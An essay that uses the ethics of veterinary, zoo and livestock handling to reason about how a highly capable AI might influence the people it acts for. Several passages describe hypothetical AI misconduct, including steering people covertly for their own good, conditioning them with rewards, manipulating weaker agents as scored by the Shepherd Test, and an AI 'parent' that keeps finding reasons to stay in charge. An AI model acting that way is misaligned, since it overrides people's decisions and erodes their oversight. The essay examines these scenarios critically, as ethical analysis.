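# What the handling of animals shows about an AI's influence over the people it serves

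## Handlers, animals and the people an AI acts for

A vet giving a cat an injection knows which disease the injection prevents but can't explain that to the cat, which experiences only a strange room, unfamiliar hands and a needle. Most dogs and cats are afraid at the vet's, according to *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats*. Barrios, Ruiz and Damián (2025) point out in *Tools for the Approach of Fear, Anxiety, and Stress in the Domestic Feline* that anxiety can interfere with diagnosis and treatment, and that stress is one reason owners avoid bringing their cats in.

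A vet can inject a cat in several ways. She can grip it by the scruff and be quick. She can take the top off the carrier and leave the cat in the bottom half, partly hidden under a blanket. Cats often prefer to be examined in this kind of place, according to *Minimising Stress for Patients in the Veterinary Hospital*. Or she can put down food and inject the cat while it eats. The gentler methods are better for the cat, and they are also good ways to get an animal to go along with something it never agreed to and cannot assess. When is such influence legitimate, and is gentleness enough to make it so?

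Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly act on people's behalf, and a system much more capable than the people it acts for would be partly in the position of a vet. It would understand more than they did about what it was doing, and it could steer them, perhaps without their ever noticing. Vets, zoo keepers and stockmen have long influenced creatures that understand less than they do, and they have worked out norms for doing it. Some of those norms may carry over to an AI, but others probably make sense only because the weaker party is an animal.

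### Whom each handler serves

An agent acts for someone else, called the principal, whose instructions or interests the agent ought to serve. For example, someone selling a house is the principal of her estate agent. A weaker principal is less capable than the agent acting for it, so the agent can steer it. A handler is anyone who directs an animal's behaviour, such as a vet, keeper, trainer or stockman.

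A principal in the full sense gives an agent instructions and has a claim on the agent's loyalty. An animal has at best a claim on its handler's loyalty, so it is mostly wrong to treat the handler as the agent and the animal as the principal.

The stockman is the clearest case. He works for the owner of the herd (who may be himself), and the owner decides what the cattle are for and when they go to slaughter. The Scottish Government's code of practice, *Welfare of cattle*, ranks the stock-keeper as the most significant influence on their welfare. His employer cannot waive his legal duties to protect that welfare. The Dairy Council's *Farmed Animal Welfare* (2013) explains that welfare legislation binds owners and anyone looking after cattle on their behalf, whatever the terms of any contract between them. These duties protect the cattle without giving them any authority.

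A vet answers to both the owner, who is the client and gives the instructions and pays, and the animal, which is the patient, and the two can want different things. The philosopher Bernard Rollin held that the fundamental question of veterinary ethics is whether the vet's primary obligation is to the owner or to the animal. *Speaking Up* (Hernandez, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) describes the two models he offered as answers. A vet on the garage-mechanic model repairs or scraps the animal as the owner wishes, as a mechanic would a car. A vet on the paediatrician model puts the patient first and raises concerns with the owner, as a children's doctor would with a parent. Many vets claim to follow the paediatrician model, but in practice, Hernandez and colleagues observe, many dilemmas end with the client's interests put ahead of the animal's, and laws that make animals property contribute to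 this.

The professional codes show the same tension. British vets declare on entering the profession that "above all" they will endeavour to ensure the health and welfare of the animals in their care. Their regulator, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), puts animal welfare first when duties conflict in its *Code of Professional Conduct for Veterinary Surgeons*, but under the same code the client gives informed consent. The American wording is softer. *House passes updated ethics document, new transport policy* (Nolen, 2024) reports that in June 2024 the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) adopted principles under which vets serve their patients' best interests "in balance with" those of clients, the environment and the public. The AVMA's earlier principles let a client end the relationship with a vet at any time, but the animal cannot end it, complain or sue.

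Vets seem well aware of the problem. In *Patients' interests first, but …*, Springer, Sandøe and colleagues (2019) ran focus groups with 32 Austrian vets. The vets knew their duty to the patient but found that treatments such as dialysis and hip replacement had made decisions more complicated. FAWC, which advised the British government on farm animal welfare, called the farm vet's position a "trilemma" of duty to animal, client or business.

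In *The autonomy principle in companion veterinary medicine*, Hiestand (2022) argues that the profession has misdescribed the owner's role. Autonomy is rule over oneself, but an owner who accepts or refuses treatment for a dog is deciding for another creature as its proxy, and her authority to do so comes from property law. The difference matters when a vet believes that a suffering animal should be euthanized and the owner disagrees or is not ready. The vet often provides palliative care until the owner is ready, and the delay harms the animal. Hiestand wants everyone to treat the decision openly as a proxy's and judge it by the animal's best interests.

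Her account also describes a second relationship of unequal knowledge, between vet and owner, which may be more useful for thinking about AI. Vets steer owners by leaving out options they consider undesirable or by using phrases like "you wouldn't want them to suffer". The owner can ask questions and refuse, but she knows less medicine than the vet and chooses from options the vet has selected. A person relying on a very capable AI would be in a similar position. One difference is that a vet who steers an owner usually does it for the sake of a third party, the animal.

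A zoo keeper serves both the animals and the zoo, which has aims of its own. WAZA (2023), the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums, asks its members in its code of ethics to let animals "express choice and control", but also commits them to conservation, education and population management. Welfare has to be "a component" of decisions about breeding and the end of life, so other considerations can count too. CAZA (2011), the Canadian association, has its members pledge responsibility to colleagues and the public, "but most importantly to the animals under my care". Many keepers appear to feel this strongly. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt that their work was a calling were more likely to see it as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay and comfort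 for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. Such a keeper may well oppose management on an animal's behalf, but the animal did not appoint her and cannot correct her if she has misread what it needs.

The people an AI acts for choose or accept the system, tell it what they want, change their minds and object to the result. They are principals in the full sense, which is the largest difference between them and the cat.

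Work in the philosophy of AI also compares the machine to a domesticated animal. People have bred and trained dogs to live safely by human rules that dogs cannot reflect on. On this view, people could do the same with machines that lack moral agency, and would answer for them as owners answer for their dogs. The comparison suits a machine that understands less of the situation than its owner does. When the AI is more capable, the person risks being steered without noticing, so the handler's position is a better guide to the AI's.

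### Gaps in understanding, communication and power

"More capable" can refer to several differences between two parties, which need not occur together. A gap in understanding exists when one party grasps the situation and its consequences and the other does not. A gap in communication exists when they cannot convey reasons or instructions to each other. A gap in power exists when one party can bring about the outcome whatever the other wants.

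| Parties | Understanding | Communication | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet and cat | Wide | Wide: the cat can show fear or refusal but cannot take in reasons | Wide, for the length of a visit |
| Keeper and zoo animal | Wide | Wide, though training narrows it a little | Wide, often for the animal's whole life |
| Stockman and cattle | Wide | Wide | Wide, mostly through fences and gates |
| Vet and owner | Moderate, on medical matters | Narrow | Mixed: the vet frames the choice, the owner makes it and pays |
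| Very capable AI and person | Possibly wide | Narrow for instructions, wider for reasons too hard to follow | Depends on what people have handed over |

The communication gap between people and animals is partial, since animals express choices about their surroundings and animal welfare researchers use preference tests to identify those choices. But an animal cannot meet the standard that Hiestand takes from mental capacity law, which is to understand and retain the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a decision. So an animal may assent, meaning go along willingly, but it cannot consent, because consent requires the concept of a permission that one could withhold.

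Gentle handling can hide an imbalance of power without reducing it. *Humans and Goats* describes relations between people and domestic animals as "inevitably unequal" because people manage and control the animals. In *A Sector-Wide Survey of UK/British Isles Shelter Organisations Caring for Cats*, for example, most respondents reported that they usually or always held cats lightly or barely touched them during routine health checks. Most also reported sometimes or usually using a crush cage, which has a sliding section that confines the cat.

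A very capable AI could come to understand vastly more than a person does, but the two would not have the communication gap that exists between a person and a cat, because people can tell an AI what they want in ordinary language and it can answer them. Some of that gap may return if the AI's true reasons are too long or technical for the person to follow. Even then, the AI could give a summary, say what it leaves out, and let the person decide whether to go on.

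Understanding does not automatically bring power, since a client can dismiss even a brilliant lawyer. Whether people could dismiss an AI depends on what they have come to need it for. London and Heidari (2023) point out in *Beneficent Intelligence* that once people rely on a system for functions critical to their freedom or well-being, that reliance makes them vulnerable to its faults. An AI could therefore gain a good deal of power over people who had merely found it useful.

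A vet may inject a cat without explaining because the cat cannot understand an explanation. It is easy to mistake the reason because all three gaps occur together in the clinic. Being cleverer than the cat would not be enough, since that would also allow vets to inject any client less clever than they are without explaining.

### Reinforcement and punishment

Handlers cannot explain to an animal what they want, but they can change what happens after the animal does it. This method, called operant training, changes how often a behaviour occurs by changing its consequences. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment makes it less frequent. "Positive" means only that the trainer adds something, and "negative" only that the trainer takes something away.

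A dog that gets a treat for sitting will sit more often, which is positive reinforcement. A common example of negative reinforcement is a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt, which leads the driver to buckle up sooner next time. LOUIS's *Operant Conditioning*, a textbook chapter, describes how riders use the same method. They squeeze with their legs or pull on the reins, then release the pressure when the horse speeds up or turns. People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, perhaps because both involve something unpleasant, but punishment makes a behaviour less frequent. A child who loses an evening's television for hitting his sister has been punished if he hits her less afterwards. So has a dog that stops jumping on visitors because its owner shouts each time.

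Zoo keepers use operant training for medical care. At the Los Angeles Zoo, they teach animals to present parts of their bodies, which avoids a struggle. Different learners respond to different rewards. Barrios and colleagues report that about half of cats find contact with people more rewarding than food.

This kind of training works whether or not the learner understands why the trainer wants the behaviour. The driver knows what seat belts are for, and the beep still gets her to buckle up. An AI that controlled which of a person's actions led to something pleasant could train that person in the same way, but unlike an animal trainer, it couldn't justify this by the difficulty of communicating with the learner.

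### Paternalism and exploitation

Paternalism is overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Exploitation can look much the same from outside, and London and Heidari use a formal model to distinguish the two. The model builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

Let Q be the set of lives open to a person, and let v be the person's own considered valuation of them. Some lives in Q are maximal, meaning that no other available life beats them by the person's own lights:

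M(Q, v) = { b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) ≻ v(b) }

The valuation may leave some lives unranked against each other, so there can be many maximal ones. Now suppose somebody's influence changes the available set from Q to Q′. One necessary condition for this to be permissible is that for every b in M(Q, v) there is still some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b). Others may remove options, in other words, so long as each of the person's best lives still has a match at least as good by the person's own valuation. (A separate condition protects a basic minimum of capabilities.)

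Paternalists and exploiters both bring about the life they regard as best. A paternalist acts on her own conception of the other person's well-being, while an exploiter acts for his own material advantage, or a third party's, regardless of how the outcome relates to M(Q, v). London and Heidari give the example of someone who buys a monitoring system for an older adult because he values that person's safety, although the older adult would rather have privacy. This is unjustified paternalism, whereas installing the same device to sell the recordings would be exploitation.

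Under the model, paternalism is justified only when four conditions all hold. Suppose a man who means to go uptown is deep in conversation and steps onto the downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knew what the man would have chosen with a clear head, and the man was unaware of a fact that would have changed his choice. There was no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm was less of a burden to him than the wrong journey would have been. London and Heidari expect that all four conditions are rarely met.

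The vet with the cat easily meets most of these conditions. The cat is ignorant, nobody can inform it, and the prick of a needle is usually a small harm compared with the disease it prevents. The hard one to meet is knowing what the cat would choose given its goals and values. A cat has preferences, but as far as anyone can tell it has no considered plan for its life, so the vet has to judge what is in its interests instead.

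An AI acting for a competent adult faces a different difficulty. It might know the person's goals rather well, and the person might well be missing an important fact, but the AI could normally just tell them. The exceptions are emergencies, as when a car brakes for a distracted driver, and restrictions that people set up for themselves in advance, such as software that stops them sending messages when drunk. Outside such cases, an AI that steered people for their own good without telling them would fail the test, however good its judgement was.

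The distinction between paternalism and exploitation is difficult to apply in practice because it depends on aims, which are hard to infer from conduct. Cattle farming is an example. Repeated rough treatment makes farm animals more afraid of people, and the resulting stress can reduce their reproductive efficiency, according to *The Animal-Human Interface in Farm Animal Production*. An owner who cares only about calves and milk therefore has a commercial reason to hire a patient stockman. An owner who is fond of the cows also has reason to hire one, and the two herds might ordinarily receive identical treatment. The difference in aims would show when a cow cost more to keep than she earned.

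## The view that gentle handling in the animal's interest is legitimate

On the simplest view, a handler's influence over an animal is legitimate if she causes as little fear as she can and the animal ends up better off. This can be called the welfare view, since both conditions concern how the animal fares and not what it has agreed to.

The best argument for this view is that someone will control the animal anyway. An owner who keeps her cat at home instead of taking it to the vet has also decided for it, and the cat may catch a disease that a vaccine would have prevented. A stockman who leaves a gate shut has decided where the cattle will spend the day. If every option involves a human decision, it makes more sense to ask what the control does to the animal than to object to control as such.

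The view requires handlers to choose a gentle method as well as a good purpose. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which sets international standards, says in its *Introduction to the recommendations for animal welfare* (2024) that handling should not cause "injury, panic, lasting fear or avoidable stress". Because of the word "avoidable", a good purpose doesn't excuse frightening an animal if another method would have achieved it with less fear. Fear also tends to make the purpose harder to achieve. *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats* reports that sedatives work less well on stressed animals and that anaesthetics are more likely to cause complications in them.

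### How to move cattle with little fear

Cattle move away when a person comes within a certain distance, and the area inside that distance is called the flight zone. Its size depends mostly on experience. WOAH's *Slaughter of animals* (2022) explains that tame animals have a small flight zone, while that of cattle raised on open range can extend for many metres. A person who enters the zone suddenly may cause panic. Handlers therefore work at its edge, close enough to make the animal move but not so close that it flees, as MSU Extension (1991) advises.

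In a single-file passage, cattle walk forward if the handler approaches from behind the shoulder and back up if she approaches from in front of it, so the shoulder is known as the point of balance. In a large pen or a field, the point may be further forward, just behind the eye, according to *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance for Low Stress Handling*. Cattle stop and turn to look when a person walks into their blind spot because, according to Alabama Extension's *Alabama Beef Quality Assurance Using Handling Facilities Correctly* (2021), they want to know where the person is at all times.

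Stockmen call stepping into the flight zone "applying pressure" and stepping out "releasing" it. Cattle move when the handler enters and stop when she leaves, as long as they can still see her. The release is a form of negative reinforcement, as it is in riding. Low-stress handling therefore still uses some fear. The handler relies on the animals' mild wish to keep away from people and tries not to turn it into panic.

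Suppose four steers are standing nose to tail in a chute, a passage wide enough for one animal. It leads to a squeeze chute, which holds each steer still for a vaccination. The handler waits near the front, outside the flight zone, while the first steer gets its injection and leaves. Then she steps in close and walks towards the back of the line, opposite to the direction she wants the cattle to go. When she passes the second steer's shoulder, it walks forward into the squeeze chute. She steps out of the zone before passing the third steer's shoulder, and that steer stays where it is. If she wanted the whole line to move up, she would keep walking past one shoulder after another.

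She then returns to the front at a distance, because walking back close to the chute would drive the cattle backwards. *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance to Improve Handling* explains that cattle tend to move in the opposite direction to a person who walks deep in their flight zone. She hasn't needed to hit or shock any of them, and she hasn't needed to shout, which Washington State University warns can be as stressful to cattle as an electric prod.

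Many stockmen get this wrong. In *The Stockman's Scorecard*, Yost, Yates and colleagues (2020) had observers score 86 stockmen at 39 Texas feedlots. Twenty-four stood in front of an animal while tapping it on the rear, which signals it to move forward and backward at once. Twenty-seven were slow to apply or release pressure. Twenty-nine filled the crowd pen, the holding area that feeds the chute, more than half full.

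A steer may stop even when the handler does everything right. It may have seen a shadow on the floor, a reflection on metal or a person up ahead, or felt air blowing in its face. The remedy is to find and remove the distraction, for example by hanging a curtain to block the next animal's view. This spares the cattle some fear, and also some force, because handlers tend to use the prod when cattle keep stopping.

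### Evidence from slaughter plants

Yost and colleagues cite a comparison from Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who has advised slaughter plants since the early 1970s. About 4.5% of cattle vocalised (mooed or bellowed) under skilled handlers, and nearly 22% did under aggressive ones. In *The feasibility of using vocalization scoring as an indicator of poor welfare*, Grandin (1998) reported that 112 of 1,125 cattle in six commercial plants vocalised, all but two of them immediately after something unpleasant, such as a shock or a slip.

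In four of the plants, handlers moved the cattle at a walk in small groups and used electric prods only on animals that refused to move. In those plants, 1.1%, 2.6%, 6.6% and 7.5% of the cattle vocalised, an average of about 4.5%. In the other two plants, handlers prodded 90% and 76% of the cattle, and 32% and 12% vocalised, an average of 22%.

When the two rough plants stopped the excessive prodding, the share of animals vocalising fell from 32% to 12% in one and from 12% to 3% in the other. The animals that still vocalised were reacting to missed stuns and to a restraining device that pressed too hard, which patient handling could not have prevented. This drop is better evidence than the comparison with the other four plants, which is weak by itself because the plants probably differed in more than their handlers.

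Equipment made a large difference in Grandin's next study too. *Cattle vocalizations are associated with handling and equipment problems* (Grandin, 2001) covered 5,806 cattle in 48 plants, five of which then made changes. Three lit a dark entrance or added a false floor that hid a drop, after which fewer cattle balked and handlers used the prod less. A fourth turned down the prod's voltage. The fifth loosened a neck restraint, and the share of cattle vocalising there fell from 23% to zero. Across the five plants, the share fell from 12.8% to 0.8%.

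These studies count calls, but a silent steer can still be afraid. A calm handler doesn't guarantee calm cattle either. Yost's observers described 70% of the stockmen as calm but only 30% of the groups of cattle, and a stockman's score had very little relation to the mood of the cattle he handled. Breeding and earlier treatment also affect how cattle behave, even when they are handled well. Anyone who holds the welfare view therefore has to look for signs of fear in the animal itself.

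### Evidence from veterinary clinics

Vets have a harder job than stockmen because they have to touch the animal, often where it hurts. *Effect of a Standardized Four-Week Desensitization and Counter-Conditioning Training Program* (Stellato, Jajou et al., 2019) cites a study in which 78.5% of dogs were fearful during an examination. At a German veterinary hospital, fewer than half of the dogs walked in calmly, and 13.3% had to be dragged or carried. In another study, even being weighed increased signs of stress in 53% of dogs.

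Squair, Proudfoot and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Changing Veterinary Handling Techniques on Canine Behaviour and Physiology*, tested a gentler kind of visit on 28 dogs. Each dog came to the clinic four times over eight weeks, and all had routine care at the first visit. After that, 14 dogs chosen at random continued with routine care and 14 had low-stress visits. At the low-stress visits, the clinician wore no white coat and examined the dogs on the floor or on their owners' laps while the dogs licked cheese or liver paste from a mat. If a dog walked off, the clinician adjusted the examination to the position it preferred. The clinician also put numbing cream on the dogs' legs before using a needle. Between visits, owners in the low-stress group practised parts of the examination at home, while the other owners petted their dogs.

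The two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or any of the blood measures at any single visit. Cortisol, a stress hormone, fell in both groups between the first visit and the last, and fell further in the low-stress group. For the same test statistic, Z = 1.75, Squair and colleagues give both p < 0.08, which allows for a difference in either direction, and p < 0.04, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. They report the second in the abstract. A combined stress index improved significantly in the low-stress group (p = 0.03) and did not change significantly in the other (p = 0.29), but these results compare each group with itself rather than with the other.

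The trial had other weaknesses. The clinician knew which dogs were in which group, and three dogs in the low-stress group needed anxiety medication when gentler methods failed. But owners stayed with their dogs in both groups, which reduces distress and may have made the difference look smaller than it would be in an ordinary clinic. The low-stress visits probably helped somewhat, but they changed so many things at once that it's impossible to tell which changes mattered.

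Stellato and colleagues had tried to do more of the training at home. They recruited dogs with mild to moderate fear of the vet and asked some of the owners to train their dogs for four weeks. The training combined desensitisation (gradual exposure to what frightens the dog) with counter-conditioning (pairing it with something the dog likes). Twice a week, owners handled the dog as a vet would and gave it treats. Once a week, they took it to the clinic for a short visit with no examination.

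Of the 27 owners in the training group who finished the study, 12 (44%) did not do enough of the training, although they had volunteered and were being paid. Stellato and colleagues left their dogs out of the analysis and compared the remaining 15 with 22 untrained dogs. The untrained dogs were more likely to hold themselves low during the examination, with an odds ratio of 3.79 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 16.3, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. Trembling, avoidance, vocalising and heart rate did not differ. Leaving out the less diligent owners also made the groups not quite random, since people who stick to a training plan may differ in other ways. Most owners who did the training thought their dogs had improved.

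Vets can value gentle methods and still find them hard to use. For *In their own words*, Nakonechny, Schroeder and Stellato (2026) interviewed 17 vets in Canada and the United States. All of them saw value in stress-reducing methods and used treats, play, petting or praise, and twelve gave dogs time to get used to the room. But they also described obstacles such as fifteen-minute appointments, too few trained staff, a lack of quiet rooms and the cost of sedation. Some had colleagues who saw no point in going slowly, and one had lost clients who thought the practice was too soft on their dogs. Vets who controlled their own schedules found gentle handling easier, and one who ran a single-vet practice gave every patient half an hour.

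Another vet said that on a busy day, staff sedate an aggressive dog for their own safety, but go ahead with the examination if the dog is "just freezing". Freezing can be a sign of severe fear, so here a dog's fear received less attention because the dog was no danger to anyone.

Working in a clinic may also change what people will accept. Carroll, Cisneros and colleagues (2022), in *Dog Owner Perceptions of Veterinary Handling Techniques*, surveyed 1,176 dog owners, most of whom preferred light restraint. Owners who had worked in the veterinary field were more willing to accept full-body restraint of a fearful dog. Their odds of accepting it were 1.8 times those of other owners for medium and large dogs, and 3.6 times for small dogs. This may be because they knew better what an examination requires, or because they had got used to this kind of restraint.

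### Calm cattle at the slaughterhouse

People often ask Grandin whether cattle know they are going to die. Early in her career, she watched cattle go through a vaccination chute at a feedlot and, on the same day, watched others go up the chute at a slaughter plant. Grandin (2001) recalls in *Welfare of cattle during slaughter and the prevention of nonambulatory (downer) cattle* that they behaved the same way in both places, and she concluded that they did not know. But her observation also counts against treating calm as a sign that handlers are serving an animal's interests, since the cattle about to be slaughtered behaved no differently from those about to be vaccinated.

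Slaughter plants have financial reasons to keep animals calm. Grandin (2021) reports in *Cattle and Pigs Are Easy to Move and Handle* that electric prods and other rough methods in the last five minutes before stunning are associated with pale, soft pork and tougher beef. Longer stress uses up the sugar stored in cattle's muscles and produces dark beef, which shoppers dislike. Price reductions for dark beef cost the Canadian industry more than $10 million in 2016–2017.

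Even making animals comfortable around people can benefit a meat plant. Grandin describes a pork plant that needed five or six full-time workers to handle pigs that could no longer walk. Its suppliers changed their breeding, cut back on a growth-promoting drug and began walking through the pens every day, so that the pigs learned to get up and move away quietly. The plant then needed only one half-time worker for the job. The changes reduced the pigs' suffering and saved the plant several workers' wages.

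Familiarity with people doesn't always protect the animal, either. Chávez-Balderas, Méndez Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Antemortem Handling*, followed 202 steers in Mexico to slaughter. Half were Holsteins raised in confinement with frequent human contact, and half were crossbreds from open range. Forty-four Holsteins let people touch them and no crossbreds did. Yet during loading, handlers hit the Holsteins 100 times and the crossbreds 28 times, and more of the Holsteins had bruises and dark meat. Because breed and upbringing varied together, the study can't separate their effects. Handlers may have hit the Holsteins more because a steer with almost no flight zone doesn't move away when someone steps towards it.

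Someone who holds the welfare view can accept all of this and reply that we should judge means and ends separately. Fear is bad for a steer wherever the chute leads, so a quiet walk is better for it than a walk with electric shocks. Calm handling is not evidence for or against killing the steer. Handlers can be rough while vaccinating a steer, which benefits it, and gentle while leading it to slaughter, which does not. Some people would add that a death without fear or pain does not harm an animal that has no plans for the future. That may or may not be right, but they would need grounds other than the animal's calm.

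The reply seems correct, but it weakens the view in practice. An observer can at least count the signs of fear, but the stronger party judges whether the animal is better off, often with money at stake. The two conditions also affect each other, because gentle methods can make a bad end easier to reach. This matters little for cattle, since a steer that balks at a slaughter plant only gets prodded. But people's alarm often stops a harmful plan, and an AI that could carry out such a plan without alarming anyone would remove that protection.

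### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, use the treatment of animals as a model for judging an AI far more capable than people. They call their proposal the Shepherd Test, because a shepherd tends and guards a flock but sometimes culls it. They ran no experiments, but propose placing a capable AI among simpler agents, mostly in simulation, and observing how it treats them.

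In the 2025 version, an AI A_S gets four scores between 0 and 1 for its behaviour towards a set of weaker agents A:

B(A_S, A) = (I, C, K, P)

I is how far the AI uses weaker agents for its own goals, C is how far it controls what they do, K is how much it cares for them without direct benefit to itself, and P is how much it prioritizes its own preservation. To pass, the AI must reach thresholds far above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation, while the threshold for care lies within a limited range. So an AI that looked after weaker agents and never used them would fail. A pass seems to mean that the AI behaves like a dominant species, which is a reason to worry about it. Yet Bouneffouf and colleagues expect an AI that passes to see the danger in "domesticating" humans and avoid it, and it's hard to see how the scores would ensure this.

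They dropped the pass mark in *The Shepherd Test*, the version that appeared in 2026 at the AI conference AAAI-26. The four scores there are different:

B(A_S, A) = (N, M, I, E)

N stands for nurturing the weaker agents without direct benefit to the AI, M for manipulating them "in favor of its own utility", I for using them as instruments, and E for the quality of the AI's ethical reasoning about how it affects them. People would use the scores to compare the risks of systems before giving them a task. Bouneffouf and colleagues now present the ethics of human–animal relations as a warning about how the powerful excuse what they do, and state that it gives no blueprint for how AI should treat people.

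One of their examples is a household robot that shares a home with a cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot's rewards depend only on how well the household runs. It might help the cleaning robot get unstuck, or it might leave the toy broken and keep the pet away from the charger to save power. Afterwards, someone asks it to justify what it did.

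Scoring care and use separately partly answers the slaughter objection. A slaughter plant would score high on use however quietly its staff moved the cattle, while a vet who injects a cat as it eats would score low.

But the definition of M leaves a large gap. An AI might steer a man away from a job he wants because it expects him to be happier in another. It gains nothing by this, so its manipulation score would stay low, and its nurturing score might even rise. In London and Heidari's terms, the test would detect exploitation but not paternalism. The ethical reasoning score is unlikely to fill the gap, because a very capable system could probably produce an impressive justification for most things. None of the four scores depends on whether the weaker agents can refuse, or on what they have asked for.

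### The AI as a parent

A short essay on the forum LessWrong, *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?*, proposes a warmer model, in which the AI is the parent and humanity is the child. The essay is a sketch, which its author describes as "riffing". The author finds "oracle" and "genie" poor descriptions of a very capable AI, partly because either might go along with malicious or ill-informed requests, while a good parent wouldn't.

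Under the model, an AI would have to do more than a vet who handles an animal gently. It would protect people from catastrophe but let them make small mistakes. It would withdraw its support as they became more competent, respect values that differ from its own and put people's lives before its own existence. In the Shepherd Test, by contrast, the AI weighs its own survival against the good of the weaker party.

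The parent model differs most from the simple welfare view in what counts as being better off. A keeper can give a zoo animal an excellent life without ever preparing it to live without her. A parent who never prepared a child to live independently would have failed, even if the child was happy and never afraid. On the parent model, an AI that kept people content and increasingly dependent would be doing badly, while the simple welfare view might not count that dependence as a harm.

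The parenting model is less useful for settling who decides. Somebody has to judge which mistakes are small and when people are competent enough to manage alone, and in a family that is mostly the parent. People accept this partly because it ends when children grow up and become roughly as capable as their parents. Humanity might never catch up with an AI that kept improving, and the AI could then keep finding reasons to stay in charge. The author wants people to keep "crucial agency" and gain more of it over time, but doesn't specify which decisions that covers.

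Most of the people an AI would act for are also adults. A mother can reasonably ignore a three-year-old's instructions about bedtime. If a forty-year-old woman asks an AI to sell her house and the AI thinks this is a mistake, it should probably tell her so, but the decision is hers.

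## The view that an animal's agreement and refusal carry authority

Some philosophers think that animals, like people, are entitled to make certain decisions for themselves, and that a handler should respect those decisions even when she could choose better. On this view, even a gentle handler with a good purpose needs the animal's agreement in matters it understands.

Pepper and Healey give the most detailed defence of this view in *Interspecies Justice* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2021). They begin with what it means for a person to have authority over a decision. When a competent patient refuses a life-saving operation, the surgeon must leave the years of life she would gain out of his reasoning, rather than weigh them against her refusal. Even if he is right that the operation would be best for her, he would wrong her by performing it. The same goes for stopping an adult from having another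 glass of wine or taking up base jumping.

Pepper and Healey hold that someone has this kind of authority over a decision if she is competent to make it and her interest in making it is strong enough to give others a duty not to interfere. They argue that animals sometimes meet both conditions.

### An animal's interest in deciding

Many animals have preferences and act on them. Overriding those preferences frustrates the animal, which often knows better than its keeper what it will enjoy. A handler who cared only about welfare would accept all this. Pepper and Healey go further and hold that it is good in itself for an animal to have control over its own life.

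Their example is Esther, a 650-pound pig who lives with people and likes to spend her mornings rooting in the garden, playing with her toys and lying in the sun. Esther will never choose a career, but people also value small choices, such as whether to cuddle someone or what to have for dinner, and these make up much of what rights to autonomy protect.

Alasdair Cochrane has objected that animals cannot reflect on their values or plan their lives, so they have no intrinsic interest in ultimate control over their lives. Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, reply with an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Most people assume that an adult may decide for herself whether to eat a third chocolate bar, even though it is probably not part of her plan for her life and she may be a poor judge of whether it is good for her. Her right to decide must therefore have some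 other basis. Shiffrin suggests that it is fitting for each of us to control our own experience because we have to live through it, a reason that also applies to Esther.

The chocolate bar example isn't quite conclusive. People might protect one another's small choices because anyone who runs her own life needs some latitude. In that case, the right to make those choices would still depend on being able to run one's own life. Unwanted touching is a better example. A person grabbed by a stranger has a complaint even if this disrupts none of her plans, and it's hard to see why a pig wouldn't have the same kind of complaint.

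### Competence, one decision at a time

We have to judge competence decision by decision, because a patient may be able to decide about a mild sedative but not about a complicated course of treatment. Similarly, an animal that is incompetent to make most decisions may be competent to make a few.

The usual test in medical ethics is close to Hiestand's standard from mental capacity law, but it also requires that the choice reflect the patient's values. No dog could meet this test for a hip replacement, but a dog choosing between the couch and a walk knows nearly everything that matters about both.

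The condition that a competent chooser must have values is harder for animals to meet, since they probably don't examine their preferences and endorse them. Pepper and Healey answer that the condition exists because a competent chooser has to be able to tell benefits from harms. They think it is enough that animals experience things as good or bad for them and act accordingly.

### Why animals cannot consent

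If some decisions belong to animals, people would seem to need their permission. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks animals can give it. On his view, a dog that responds eagerly to the word "walk" has consented to going out, and it withdraws its consent if it feels the heat, sits down and refuses to move.

Pepper and Healey disagree, because consent means intentionally waiving a right and so releasing someone else from a duty. A patient who consents to surgery releases the surgeon from his duty not to cut her open. To do this, she has to know that she has the right and can waive it, and she has to intend to give permission. A dog almost certainly has no concept of permission, so it cannot intend to give any. This objection applies even though the dog knows what a walk is, unlike the usual objection that animals lack the information that informed consent requires.

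A looser definition, which treated wanting a thing as equivalent to consenting to it, would fail for people. Suppose a patient is afraid of dying and wants the operation that her doctor recommends, but refuses it for religious reasons. The doctor may not operate, even if she hopes he will overrule her and he knows this.

### Assent and dissent

Animals can show whether they are willing, and Pepper and Healey think this can serve much of the purpose of consent. An animal assents when it "wilfully" affirms something, meaning that its behaviour gives people reason to believe it wants, prefers or chooses that thing. They imagine a dog called Jay whose companion, Karen, suggests a walk. Jay picks up his ball and meets her at the gate. Karen can see that he is willing, so taking him out does not violate his rights, even though he hasn't waived any.

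An animal usually dissents by actively resisting, for example by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. A lack of enthusiasm isn't normally dissent, because animals, like people at the dentist, can go along with something they don't enjoy. A handler needs more evidence of willingness when more is at stake. Indifference may be enough for stroking a dog, but it isn't enough for riding a horse.

An animal's assent makes an action permissible only if it is voluntary and the animal understands enough. Assent is voluntary only if the animal had a real chance to refuse and nobody obtained its assent by threatening violence or deprivation. The handler must also justifiably believe that the animal knows what it is agreeing to. Karen can be confident that Jay knows an open car door means a drive, but a stranger couldn't be.

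One of Pepper and Healey's examples is hard to reconcile with the rule about threats. They write that a dog may reluctantly assent to a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen. If the dog dislikes the kitchen because it will be alone there, this looks rather like assent under threat of deprivation. Perhaps a short spell in the kitchen is too mild to count. But they leave open how much coercion makes assent invalid, so a handler could put a good deal of pressure on an animal and still describe its assent as a choice.

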